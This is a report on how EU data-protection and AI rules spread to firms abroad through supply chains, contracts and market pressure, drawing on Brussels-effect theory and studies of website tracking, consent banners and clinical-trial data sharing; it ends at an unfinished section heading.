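# How regional AI rules spread through multinational research supply chains

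## Research supply chains and the ways a rule can travel along them

A research supply chain is the set of companies and institutions that carry out a piece of research, from the one that commissions it to the last subcontractor. In many chains, a company in one country pays for the work and companies in several others do it, each under its own national law. Research rules differ by country or region. For example, the European Union (EU) has a data protection law and an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, and the United States has regulations for drug trials. A rule from one region may change how a hospital or a software company on another continent works, or it may have no effect beyond the first contract. It is now also uncertain how far AI rules reach, because some companies in these chains build on an AI model that another company developed.

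### The companies and their contracts

In an invented example, five organizations outside the EU are involved in one drug trial. A drug company in Japan wants to test a new medicine that it hopes to sell in the EU and elsewhere. It hires a British company to run the trial. The British company signs up a hospital in Brazil, where doctors give the medicine to patients. The hospital pays a Canadian firm to pull the trial data out of its patient records, which the firm does with a language model rented from an American developer.

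The drug company is the sponsor, the company or institution that starts a clinical trial and is legally responsible for it. The British company is a contract research organisation (CRO), which runs trials, tests or data work for a sponsor. The American regulations in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* define a CRO more narrowly, as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing or monitoring the trial. Under those regulations, the contract transfers those obligations to the CRO, and the regulator can act against a CRO that fails to meet them. The Canadian firm is a vendor, a company that supplies software, data or services. Its customer here is a hospital, but vendors can also supply a sponsor, a CRO or a website. The American developer is the model provider, a company that develops an AI model and makes it available to others.

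The longest path through this chain involves four contracts, and the companies at its two ends may never have heard of each other. The chain is a little shorter in real trials, because the sponsor should also have an agreement with the hospital under the international standard for good clinical practice (GCP). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree common technical guidelines, publishes this standard. The standard classes both CROs and vendors as "service providers", meaning anyone whose service the sponsor or the trial doctor uses to carry out trial-related activities. The Canadian vendor clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether the model provider does, because its only customer is the vendor.

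These contracts also determine much of what a regulator can see. The ICH standard calls for agreements that let regulators, "domestic and foreign", inspect the hospital and the service providers, with direct access to their records. A European inspector has no authority over a hospital in Brazil but may still be able to inspect it because the hospital agreed to this in writing. The same applies to the Canadian vendor if its contract contains the clause. Inspection of the model provider is much less likely, because a vendor that rents a model on standard commercial terms cannot promise access to the provider's offices.

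### Five routes for a rule

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, objects that people use "Brussels effect" loosely for any way EU standards come to govern companies elsewhere. Greenleaf distinguishes four ways: laws that apply abroad by their own terms, copying by foreign legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and adoption in international agreements and technical standards. Supply chains call for a slightly different list, so this report treats international agreements as a form of copying and adds two routes that depend on the links between companies, the market gate and the contract.

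A law has extraterritorial scope when it applies to companies outside the territory of the authority that made it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has this scope, and so does the AI Act, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes as the first binding AI regulation to have it. If such a law covers the American model provider, the provider owes the duty directly, regardless of what is in the contracts. However, a regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the regulator's territory.

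A market gate is a regulator's decision, such as a drug approval, that a company needs before it can sell its product. The regulator needs no power over the hospital. If it finds the hospital's records unreliable, the sponsor may lose the data and perhaps the approval, so the sponsor has a strong reason to pass the rule down the chain. But the regulator can only detect problems in what it examines, so a vendor's use of a language model could pass unnoticed if it leaves no trace in the application.

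Contract flow-down means passing a legal duty to a supplier by writing it into the contract. This can extend a rule to places where the regulator has no jurisdiction, but the supplier then owes the duty to its customer rather than to the regulator. The hospital, for example, answers to the CRO, which may or may not choose to enforce the clause.

These three routes all depend on a study or product having some connection with the strict region. The other two can carry a rule to research that has none. First, a company may apply one standard everywhere because a second procedure isn't worth the trouble. If the British CRO does so, Brazilian hospitals will meet European requirements even in trials of medicines that nobody plans to sell in Europe. Second, another government may copy the rule into its own law, and the hospital then answers to a local inspector. *The Global Majority in International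 AI Governance* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, reports critics' concern that EU models fit badly where social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ from the EU's.

A rule that spreads by one route often starts spreading by another. For example, a sponsor worried about a European approval writes a clause into its contract with the CRO, and the CRO then adds the clause to the template it uses for all clients so that it doesn't have to track what each one wants.

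### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated its conditions in *Exporting Standards* (2014). Bradford argues that market forces alone can make an EU rule global, without treaties or threats, when all five conditions hold.

The jurisdiction must have a market that exporters cannot easily give up. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars affected Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sell heavily in Europe, but had almost no effect on American ones, which sold virtually no cars there. The jurisdiction must also have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that ignore them, if necessary by excluding them from the market. It needs the political will to set strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest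 standard will usually also meet the laxer ones. Finally, the target of the rules must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot move away. Consumers meet this condition, but capital can leave for a friendlier stock exchange or tax regime.

The fifth condition, that a company's conduct be non-divisible, decides whether a rule that works inside Europe spreads beyond it. The obstacle to dividing conduct can be economic. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the product. The obstacle can also be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, American approval no longer mattered, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Google faced a technical obstacle. It found it hard to isolate its European data collection, so it adjusted its practices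 worldwide. Bradford concedes that technical obstacles may disappear as technology improves. Where conduct is easy to divide, the rule does not spread. Film distributors gave DVDs different region codes, and a multinational can follow European rules on working hours in Europe and local rules everywhere else.

Research meets these conditions unevenly. A rule about the evidence behind medicines on the European market has an inelastic target, because the patients who will take those medicines live in Europe and will stay there. Trials can move, so a sponsor that dislikes a European rule on how hospitals recruit patients can recruit them in Brazil. Trial procedures are also easier to divide than a chemical plant, because a CRO can give one checklist to hospitals in EU-linked trials and a shorter one to the rest, though a shared database is harder to split.

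### The theory applied to AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's AI rules would spread in this way. They wrote about the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, which changed before the EU adopted it in spring 2024, so their conclusions about the Act are forecasts.

They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that do not require it, from a de jure effect, in which other jurisdictions adopt rules influenced by the EU's. A company decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to offer the compliant product everywhere or maintain two versions. In reality, it makes these decisions together. Only staying and complying everywhere counts as a de facto effect.

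Their five factors follow Bradford's with some changes. They add the industry's concentration and how multinational it is to market size. They ask whether buyers outside Europe would welcome or avoid the compliant product. They replace non-divisibility with a comparison of costs, which depends heavily on when the change has to be made. If a rule forces developers to alter something fundamental early in building an AI system ("early forking"), a second version means maintaining two sets of technology side by side. A second version costs almost nothing if the rule requires only a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine.

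On that basis they expected a de facto effect for AI in medical devices and other products already under EU safety law. They thought an effect was plausible for software that manages workers, but unlikely for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets are mostly regional. For foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build, they thought an effect was likely in some cases. Much depended on whether the final law would cover such models and whether compliance would affect their initial training.

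Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. A government may adopt the EU text as a blueprint; the EU may promote its approach in international bodies; companies that already comply may lobby their own governments for the same rule; or the EU may apply pressure, for instance through trade conditions. They consider the last implausible for AI. They also disagree with Bradford about the third. Bradford treats lobbying by exporters as a main way that company practice shapes foreign law, but Siegmann and Anderljung could cite only one EU regulation for which anyone had demonstrated this, the environmental management scheme EMAS. Greenleaf likewise attributes the spread of GDPR-style laws to direct adoption by legislatures and not to prior changes in companies. The two effects therefore need separate evidence, since a country can pass an EU-style law while many of its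 companies change nothing, and companies can change their practices without a new law.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the AI Act will spread abroad as the GDPR did. Privacy was a familiar problem with established law behind it, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain and a few large companies may not come to dominate the AI market. Crum expects regulators to watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU learning from others as well as teaching them, but considered it too early in 2025 to test either view against results.

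### The company's choice in figures

Siegmann and Anderljung express the cost comparison as an inequality between profits. A company will offer its EU-compliant product outside the EU if it earns more there, after the running costs of compliance, than it would from a separate non-compliant version, after the costs of duplication. The fixed cost of meeting the EU rule does not affect the comparison, because a company that stays in the EU has already paid it.

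A simpler form is enough for a CRO whose clients pay the same fee under either procedure. Let *n* be the number of studies it runs each year outside the strict region, *d* the extra cost of applying the strict procedure to one of them, and *F* the yearly cost of keeping a second, laxer procedure going, with its own training, forms and software. One standard everywhere is cheaper when

*n* × *d* < *F*

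The following figures are invented. The CRO runs 1,000 studies a year outside the region, and running a second procedure for them would cost $500,000 a year. If the strict procedure adds $200 to each study, using it everywhere costs an extra $200,000 a year, and the CRO keeps one procedure. If it adds $2,000, the total is $2 million, and the CRO runs two. The break-even point is $500 a study.

The CRO's remaining option is to leave the strict market. Suppose its EU-linked work brings in $1.4 million a year before the cost of the rule, and applying the rule to that work costs $1 million. If the CRO stays, it must also pay the smaller of the two amounts above. At $200 a study, the total cost is $1.2 million, so the CRO stays and keeps $200,000. At $2,000 a study, the total cost is $1.5 million, so the CRO does better to leave, and the rule changes nothing in its other studies.

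Some factors complicate the simple formula. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) notes that some companies could divide their production but choose not to, because they want one global brand or do not want customers elsewhere to feel less protected than Europeans. These preferences lower *d*, perhaps below zero. Software, by contrast, can make division more attractive. If a program can apply a rule only to users or products in the territory that requires it (geofencing), *F* may become very small.

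In a supply chain, the company that chooses a procedure may not be the one that pays for it. If the CRO saves $500,000 by using a single checklist while hospitals do the extra work, it may well impose the strict procedure, which costs $2,000 a study, until the hospitals raise their prices or refuse the trials.

### How a duty gets lost

Suppose each of the four contracts in the example has a 90% chance of passing on a given duty, independently of the others. The chance that the duty reaches the model provider is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To raise that to 95%, each contract would need an almost 99% chance of passing it on.

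The links are probably not independent, because contracts share language. A sponsor's template may require the CRO to put the same clause into every subcontract, so the clause tends to appear in all of them or none. If each link still has a 0.9 chance of passing the clause on, the chance that it reaches the end of the chain could be as high as 90%, if the same chains fail at every link, or as low as 60%, if no chain fails at more than one link. The sponsor may also catch an omission, since under the ICH standard it should oversee important work that its service providers subcontract.

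The links also differ in strength. A sponsor can dictate terms to a CRO that wants its business, but a small vendor has to accept whatever terms a large model provider sets. If the first three contracts each pass the duty on with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.3, the chance that it gets through all four falls to about 22%, and a duty written into a contract may still not be carried out.

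### Documents, procedures and results

A rule can change documents without changing what people do, so it helps to separate three kinds of evidence that a rule has spread. Changed documents are new contract clauses, privacy policies, manuals or statutes. Changed procedures are differences in what people and software do, such as a hospital starting to check its records against the trial database. Changed results are differences in the outcomes the rule was meant to improve, such as fewer injured patients, more reliable data or less tracking of people online.

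Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to misread. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies, but that the policies showed few signs of the AI Act. Only Mistral, which is based in the EU, referred to it explicitly. This is fair evidence that the GDPR shaped how companies write, but weaker evidence about the AI Act, because a provider could change how it tests a model without changing its privacy policy.

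Similar legal texts can also lead to very different practice. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research on toy safety, where American and European standards are much alike, yet the EU recalled ten times as many Chinese-made toys as the United States. They also describe the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which more than a dozen countries copied although it had produced little litigation in the EU itself. Judging that directive by the number of countries that copied it would overstate its success.

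For all three kinds, it is also hard to show that a rule caused the change. Two governments may write similar rules because they face the same problem, and a contract research organization (CRO) may tighten its procedures because a client complained. The most useful studies compare companies exposed to a rule with similar companies that were not, before and after it took effect.

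## GDPR and website tracking outside Europe

Website tracking is one of the few fields in which researchers can compare companies covered by a rule with similar companies that are not. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect on May 25, 2018, and applied to some websites but not others. Like hospitals in drug trials, websites depend on chains of vendors. A news site may hire one company to count its visitors, another to fill its advertising space and a third to ask visitors for consent. Anyone with a web browser can see many of a website's links to its vendors, whereas trial records are confidential.

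### Whom the GDPR covers

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it collects or uses this data. People can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, or the deletion of data it no longer needs. Under earlier privacy law, the maximum fine was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the member state. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites to get consent for cookies they don't strictly need. A cookie is a small file that a website or vendor stores in a browser to recognize that browser later.

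Article 3 of the GDPR uses two main tests to decide which companies the law covers. A company with a branch or subsidiary in the EU must follow the GDPR in that establishment's activities, even when the people concerned live elsewhere. A company outside the EU must follow it when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there. A website's language, currency and marketing help to show whether it targets people in the EU. This second test depends on people's location rather than their citizenship, so an American shop that advertises in German and charges in euros must comply when it serves a customer in Berlin, but normally not when it serves a German tourist in Chicago.

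In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) use these tests to distinguish four cases. The GDPR applies to a website in the EU whether its visitors are European or not, and to a website outside the EU that serves Europeans. It does not apply when both the website and its visitors are outside the EU, so it does not directly require any changes that websites in this last group make. But the boundary was unclear in 2018 because regulators and courts had hardly begun to interpret Article 3, and some companies may have complied as a precaution.

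Under the GDPR, a website operator must also make sure that any vendor handling its visitors' data follows the law, and it may share liability if the vendor does not. If the operator cannot tell what the vendor does with the data, the safest choice may be to stop using that vendor.

### What a browser can and cannot see

When someone opens a web page, the page's code usually makes the browser fetch material from other companies' servers. For example, a news site may load a script from google-analytics.com. Each request gives the other company the visitor's IP address, and that company may send back a cookie. Researchers can record these requests on thousands of sites without the companies' cooperation.

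A browser's requests to vendors show only part of how data is handled. A vendor may delete the data as soon as it arrives, or a website may send data to a vendor from its own servers, which a browser cannot detect. But if the browser makes no request to a vendor, it has sent that vendor nothing. Researchers can also read privacy policies, which cover practices that a browser cannot detect but show only what a company promises.

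### The drop in May 2018

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Their data came from HTTP Archive, a public project that loads the homepages of about half a million sites, usually twice a month. They counted the outside domains from which each homepage requested material, an average of 15.6 per homepage. They sorted the sites by the location of the owner and the audience, and estimated how far the count fell immediately after May 25, 2018, allowing for the existing trend.

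| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

About 62% of the websites were in the last group, so the GDPR seems to have influenced many companies that did not have to follow it. The effect on each site was small. For a site with 15 outside domains, a fall of 2.2% is about a third of one domain.

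The decline was also brief. Websites had been adding vendors for two decades, and they soon began adding them again. By mid-November 2018, sites outside the GDPR's scope were using more third-party domains than just before it took effect. Cookie use on those sites had returned to its earlier level by October, though it stayed down for longer on sites that the GDPR covered. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups. That autumn, Apple and Mozilla released browsers that restricted tracking cookies, which may explain the second fall better than the GDPR does.

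Peukert and colleagues are cautious about attributing the changes to the GDPR, because any website in the world could have reacted to it, which left them no unaffected group for comparison. Two of their checks support a privacy explanation. Piracy sites, which they expected to ignore the law, showed no significant change. Vendors whose policies disclosed that they collected personal data lost about 6% of the websites using them, relative to other vendors. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, is another possible explanation, but requests to Facebook fell more sharply after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

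It is harder to tell why companies outside the GDPR's scope reacted. They may have found one version of a site cheaper than two, expected their own governments to copy the GDPR, or wanted to keep the option of selling in Europe. Some may also have had a few European visitors whom the researchers' traffic data missed. The most popular sites changed little, and most of the fall in tracking came from less visited ones. This is a little surprising if companies mainly wanted to avoid the cost of running separate versions for different markets, since many small sites serve only one market.

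The GDPR also affected competition among vendors. The number of websites sending requests to Google fell by about 2.4%, but many of its rivals had larger percentage declines. Google's share of the whole market rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, and its share of analytics rose by 1.4 points, from 39.4%. Its share of video players fell by 1.1 points, from almost 76%. A plausible explanation for the small overall gain is that websites prefer large vendors with legal departments because they may be liable for a vendor's mistakes. Google could also ask a user for consent once and rely on it across many services, which a small analytics company cannot do.

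### What companies promised Americans

Privacy policies suggest that the GDPR had less influence abroad. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked the policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Popular sites run from outside the EU showed 357 of these policies to Americans, and the rest came from sites aimed at German or British users. Half of the American policies gained at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, while only 20 had changed that much in a three-month period the previous winter. However, much of the new text did nothing for Americans.

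Companies differed in whether they extended their GDPR changes to users outside Europe. Amazon rewrote the privacy policies on its European sites but not its American one. WhatsApp published a new policy on its German site but did not change its American policy until 2020. Pinterest used the same policy for everyone, but it gave only users in Europe the rights to obtain, correct or delete their data. Google and Facebook, which supporters of the Brussels effect often cite, changed their policies worldwide.

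Frankenreiter measured these differences by having 150 of the American policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, the average policy met 2.98 of them for European users and 1.23 for Americans. Policies on the European sites met an average of 6.13, so compliance was incomplete even where the law clearly applied.

In Frankenreiter's sample of 150 policies from US services, 58 (39%) gave Europeans better terms than Americans. Most of the others gave neither group much, since only 10 policies in the sample met more than half of the requirements for Americans. Frankenreiter's conclusion that most US services treat the two groups differently is true of the services that strengthened their policies after the GDPR took effect, but not of the whole sample.

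*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared the policies on companies' European and American websites and found that 75% of companies used the same policy on both. *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, gives the sample as 177 firms. This result doesn't contradict the previous one, because a single policy can contain two levels of protection, as Pinterest's did. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that Americans received the same rights as Europeans.

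The studies disagree more seriously about why companies extend protections abroad. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that companies were more likely to extend requirements that were cheap to meet, which they consider consistent with the cost explanation for applying one standard everywhere. They found no support for the idea that companies feared a fine if someone applied the American policy to a European.

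Frankenreiter doubts the cost explanation. If cost were the main reason, larger websites should be more likely to keep separate standards for Americans and Europeans. Among the 70 services that strengthened their policies, however, larger sites were more likely to give both groups the same rights. Large companies may have wanted to reassure American politicians who were considering new privacy laws. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to treat everyone alike, probably because their customers care about discretion. A site's share of European visitors made no clear difference. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the results suggest that some companies had reasons other than cost.

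Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that the best predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that compliance staff in a European office persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. They did not observe this persuasion, and companies with European offices may differ in other ways. If their explanation is right, a rule can spread inside a multinational through its staff, even when no contract or regulator requires it.

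A company can also withdraw a protection it offers voluntarily. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let users ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, it had limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions." Practices may differ even when a policy is uniform. Facebook said in 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on, but according to a later US government complaint, the feature was on by default for many American users.

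### The same websites from ten countries

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a study funded by Google, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) directly tested whether websites treat Europeans differently. In January 2025, they rented computers in Germany, Spain and eight countries outside the EU, and had each one open the same 525 popular .com sites for a minute. They counted connections to domains on a public list of trackers used for advertising, analytics and social media. For most comparisons they used the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries.

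The average site made 4.8 tracker connections when the visitor was in the EU, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 it made when the visitor was elsewhere. The averages ranged from 4.2 in Germany to 11.7 in California. The websites were the same in every location, so the gap arose because the companies or their vendors responded to the visitor's location, not because popular German and American sites differ.

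The researchers also looked for consent banners, the notices that tell visitors about tracking or ask them to agree to it. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none in any country, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. These 68 sites were clearly geofencing, since they had a banner but did not show it to visitors in the other eight countries. The technical obstacle that Bradford described at Google had weakened by 2025, when many large websites routinely divided their visitors by country.

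Yu and colleagues describe the result as a moderate Brussels effect but mainly a "Brussels shield," meaning that EU law protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else. Even the moderate effect may be an overestimate, because they counted any visible privacy notice as a banner and most of the other countries also require some form of notice. Some of the 119 sites may therefore have been following Californian or Brazilian rules.

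A banner can also have different effects in different places. On a sample of 36 sites, the researchers compared visitors who accepted tracking with visitors who ignored the banner. In Germany, ignoring it cut tracker connections by 48.5%, because the law treats silence as refusal. In California, where a company may track people until they object, ignoring it cut connections by only 21.1%. Companies had extended the European-style banner more widely than the protection behind it.

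### Why the results differ

Peukert and colleagues found that tracking beyond the GDPR's scope fell over a few months in 2018, while Yu and colleagues found a large gap in tracking between Europe and everywhere else in 2025. These findings can both be right, because tracking could have fallen slightly everywhere when the GDPR took effect and still have remained much higher in the United States.

HTTP Archive visited websites from California, so it recorded what an American visitor would see. If an American company had removed trackers only for Europeans, the main data would have missed it. Peukert and colleagues therefore checked their results against data from a browser extension with users in both Europe and the United States, and found a reduction in both places.

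The samples also differ in ways that affect the cost of geofencing. The 2018 study included many small sites, which made most of the changes. The easiest response for a small site may have been to delete a vendor's code, which removes the vendor for every visitor. The 2025 study covered some of the world's largest sites, which can afford software that gives each country a different version. Such software also became more common between the two studies.

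Companies can geofence some duties more easily than others. A company can limit the right to delete data to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy. Changing which vendors a page loads in each country takes software, and redesigning the site or its database separately for Europeans may take much more work. This helps explain why Frankenreiter found that legal rights spread so little, while Peukert and colleagues found some spread in the use of vendors. It also fits Siegmann and Anderljung's point about early forking, at least until companies can buy a cheap tool for keeping the two versions separate.

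### Does enforcement explain the gap?

Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require consent before tracking, as the EU does, and Brazil modeled its law closely on the GDPR. Yet the popular .com sites tracked visitors in these countries much more than visitors in Germany and Spain. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* attributes the difference to enforcement. Yu and colleagues also favor this explanation, though they say their data can show only a correlation.

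The evidence is weaker than that headline implies. Yu and colleagues graded each country's enforcement themselves as high, medium or low, based on regulators' activity and their best-known cases. They gave only Germany and Spain the top grade. The main figure beside that grade, 833 fines worth about €3 billion, covers the whole EU, not just those two countries. Germany and Spain were also the only EU members in the study, so it cannot separate the effect of high enforcement from the effects of anything else EU countries share, such as the ePrivacy Directive or a market that companies do not want to lose.

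Other comparisons in the same data fit the explanation badly. Australia and California received a medium grade but had the most tracking, while four countries with a low grade had less. This is probably because Australia and California let companies track people until they object. South Korea also received a medium grade. Only 1.8% of its popular local sites showed a banner, but its popular local sites as a whole averaged about as few tracker connections as Spain's.

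A fairer test would keep the law the same and vary only the enforcement. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) comes close by comparing countries within Europe. It uses web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024. It measures compliance by whether banners with an option to accept tracking also had an option to reject it. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both options rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The archives missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

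Reject buttons were more common in countries where regulators had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) or had published guidance on banners (0.62). Squaring these correlations shows that cases alone account for about 18% of the variation between countries and guidance alone for about 38%, so much of the variation could have other causes. Slovakia, for example, had no recorded cases or guidance, but 42.74% of its banners had a reject option by 2024. Regulators may also be more active in countries where the public already cares about privacy, and that concern could itself raise compliance.

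The timing of changes in France provides better evidence. On December 31, 2021, the French regulator, CNIL, penalized Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. The number of French sites with a reject button rose noticeably by March 2022 and again by September. There had been no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies, or when its grace period for compliance ended in March 2021. In France, penalizing two famous companies seems to have influenced other websites more than guidance did, even though guidance had the stronger correlation across countries. Google also redesigned its banner throughout the EU, so the French regulator affected what people saw in other countries.

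Enforcement probably matters, but these studies cannot show that it explains most of the gap between Europe and countries with similar laws. To test this, researchers would need to follow a country such as Brazil before and after its regulator began to penalize tracking, and compare it with a country where enforcement did not change.

### The companies that supply the banners

Many websites use ready-made consent software, which displays the banner, records the visitor's choice and may switch trackers on or off accordingly. Dimova and colleagues found such software on 11.6% of their European sites in 2018 and 40.29% in 2024. By 2024, OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google together supplied about 60% of the sites that used it. Google's share may be overestimated, because the researchers could not always distinguish its consent tool from a related product for visitors who block advertisements.

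A change by one of these vendors could alter thousands of websites at once. Compliance varies widely by vendor. In 2024, 55.16% of Cookiebot banners and 49.19% of OneTrust banners had a reject option, compared with 13.39% of banners from Cookies Consent, a free tool, and 26.69% of banners without an identified vendor. Some of this difference may come from the customers, since a company worried about the GDPR is more likely to pay for a well-known product.

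Dimova and colleagues found little sign that the vendors drove improvement, although they had expected it. Compliance rose at about the same time on sites with and without consent software, which suggests that website owners were responding to events such as the French penalties. If a vendor had required a reject button, nearly all of its customers' banners should have gained one within a short time, but this didn't happen with any of the major vendors. Their customers could change the settings, and some vendors advertised tools for getting more visitors to agree.

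Pressure on website owners worked in one case. In May 2021, the privacy group noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used OneTrust, and 42% of them had fixed their problems by August. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33.33% in March 2021 to 47.47% in December 2022. Because noyb had contacted the websites rather than OneTrust, the vendor's role in the improvement is uncertain.

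Vendors can also spread legal text to companies that would not pay a lawyer to write it. Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino (2026) studied privacy policies around a revision of Swiss data protection law. After the revision, companies disclosed more of what the Swiss law required and more of what the GDPR required. The researchers call this consistent with a Brussels effect but not direct evidence of one. They also suspect that small companies rely on policy-generating software, some of which is free and some of which costs around $100 a year. If a generator uses one template for several countries, its customers may adopt European wording unintentionally.

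Consent software can also limit a European rule's effects to Europe. In the ten-country study, 990 of 4,200 page visits included a connection to a OneTrust address with "geolocation" in its name. The software was apparently looking up the visitor's location, which is the first step in showing a banner to a person in Madrid but not to one in Toronto. A website that buys this feature does not have to build a second system itself, so treating the two visitors differently may cost very little.

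Dimova and colleagues want regulators to supervise the vendors directly and to reconsider when a vendor should share legal responsibility with its customers. This could improve many European websites faster than complaints against one owner at a time. It would help visitors outside Europe only if the vendors applied the same settings there, and their customers may prefer to pay for the option of using different ones.

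## GDPR and the sharing of medical research data

Medical researchers often cannot treat Europeans separately, as websites can, because a study of a rare cancer, for example, may need patients from several continents in one dataset. If some of the patients are in Europe, the GDPR sets conditions for the companies that handle their records and for sending those records abroad. Most of these conditions take the form of contracts, so the records cannot be shared with a recipient that cannot sign.

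### Processor contracts and transfer rules

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In a drug trial, the sponsor is normally the controller and the contract research organization (CRO) is a processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them in which the CRO agrees to follow the sponsor's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the sponsor respond to patients' requests, and return or delete the data when the work ends.

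If the CRO hires a laboratory or software company to handle the data, the GDPR requires it to get the sponsor's written authorization and to put the same obligations into its contract with that subcontractor. The CRO also stays liable to the sponsor for the subcontractor's failures, which gives it a reason to check the subcontractor's compliance.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts sending personal data to international organizations or to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have one. Without an adequacy decision, the sender needs "appropriate safeguards", usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses, whose wording the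 parties cannot change.

If no safeguard is available, the law allows exceptions, for example when the patient explicitly consents or the transfer serves an important public interest. Regulators read these exceptions narrowly. Bentzen, Castro and colleagues write in *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers* that the exceptions do not cover the repeated transfers a long project needs. Remote access also counts as a transfer, so an analyst in Chicago who opens a file on a server in Brussels needs the same legal basis as one who receives a copy.

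Removing patients' names does not usually exempt data from these rules. Researchers usually replace each name with a code, and the hospital keeps the key. The GDPR calls this pseudonymization and generally treats the result as personal data. Truly anonymous data fall outside the law, but a genome or a detailed medical history can identify someone without a name, as three networks of European academies point out in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research*, discussed below. Removing enough detail to prevent identification may make the data useless for research.

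### From a French hospital to an American analyst

Suppose a patient at a hospital in Lyon joins a trial run by a Danish drug company. The company hires a Belgian contract research organization (CRO), which subcontracts the statistics to a firm in North Carolina. The table traces the patient's record, using requirements from the European CRO Federation's *Code of Conduct For Service Providers in Clinical Research* (2024), which explains how the GDPR applies to the industry.

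| Step | Documents | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital collects the data and replaces the patient's name with a code | Trial protocol, patient information and consent form, contract with the sponsor | What the hospital collects and what it tells the patient |
| The Belgian CRO receives the coded record | Data processing agreement with the sponsor | What the CRO may do with the data and how it must protect them |
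| The CRO hires the American firm | Sponsor's written authorization; second data processing agreement, between the CRO and the firm | The firm's duties, which match the CRO's |
| The analyst in North Carolina opens the record | Sponsor's written instructions on transfers; standard contractual clauses with an assessment of American law, or the firm's certification under the current EU-US arrangement | The legal basis for sending the data abroad |

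The sponsor can give general permission for subcontractors instead of approving each one individually. The CRO then announces each new subcontractor and allows time for objections. EUCROF gives the example of 30 days' notice. The CRO may treat the sponsor's silence as approval.

In another of EUCROF's examples, a sponsor tells a CRO to hire a particular vendor, but the vendor refuses the sponsor's security terms. The sponsor tells the CRO to accept the vendor's preferences, and the CRO audits the vendor to establish that its measures protect the data equally well. The outcome depends heavily on the quality of the audit.

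Delegating a duty also doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. In May 2026 the French regulator, CNIL, fined the French arm of IQVIA, a multinational CRO and health data company, €5 million. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) explains that one of the company's databases drew on records from about 14,000 pharmacies, and that IQVIA relied on the pharmacists to tell customers about it. Investigators checked four pharmacies and found that none had done so. The pharmacies' software also sent IQVIA data about customers who had refused. CNIL held IQVIA responsible because it was the controller. The case involved no foreign transfer, but it shows that delegated duties can go unperformed even when the the company responsible is large and under regulatory supervision.

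### When the recipient cannot sign

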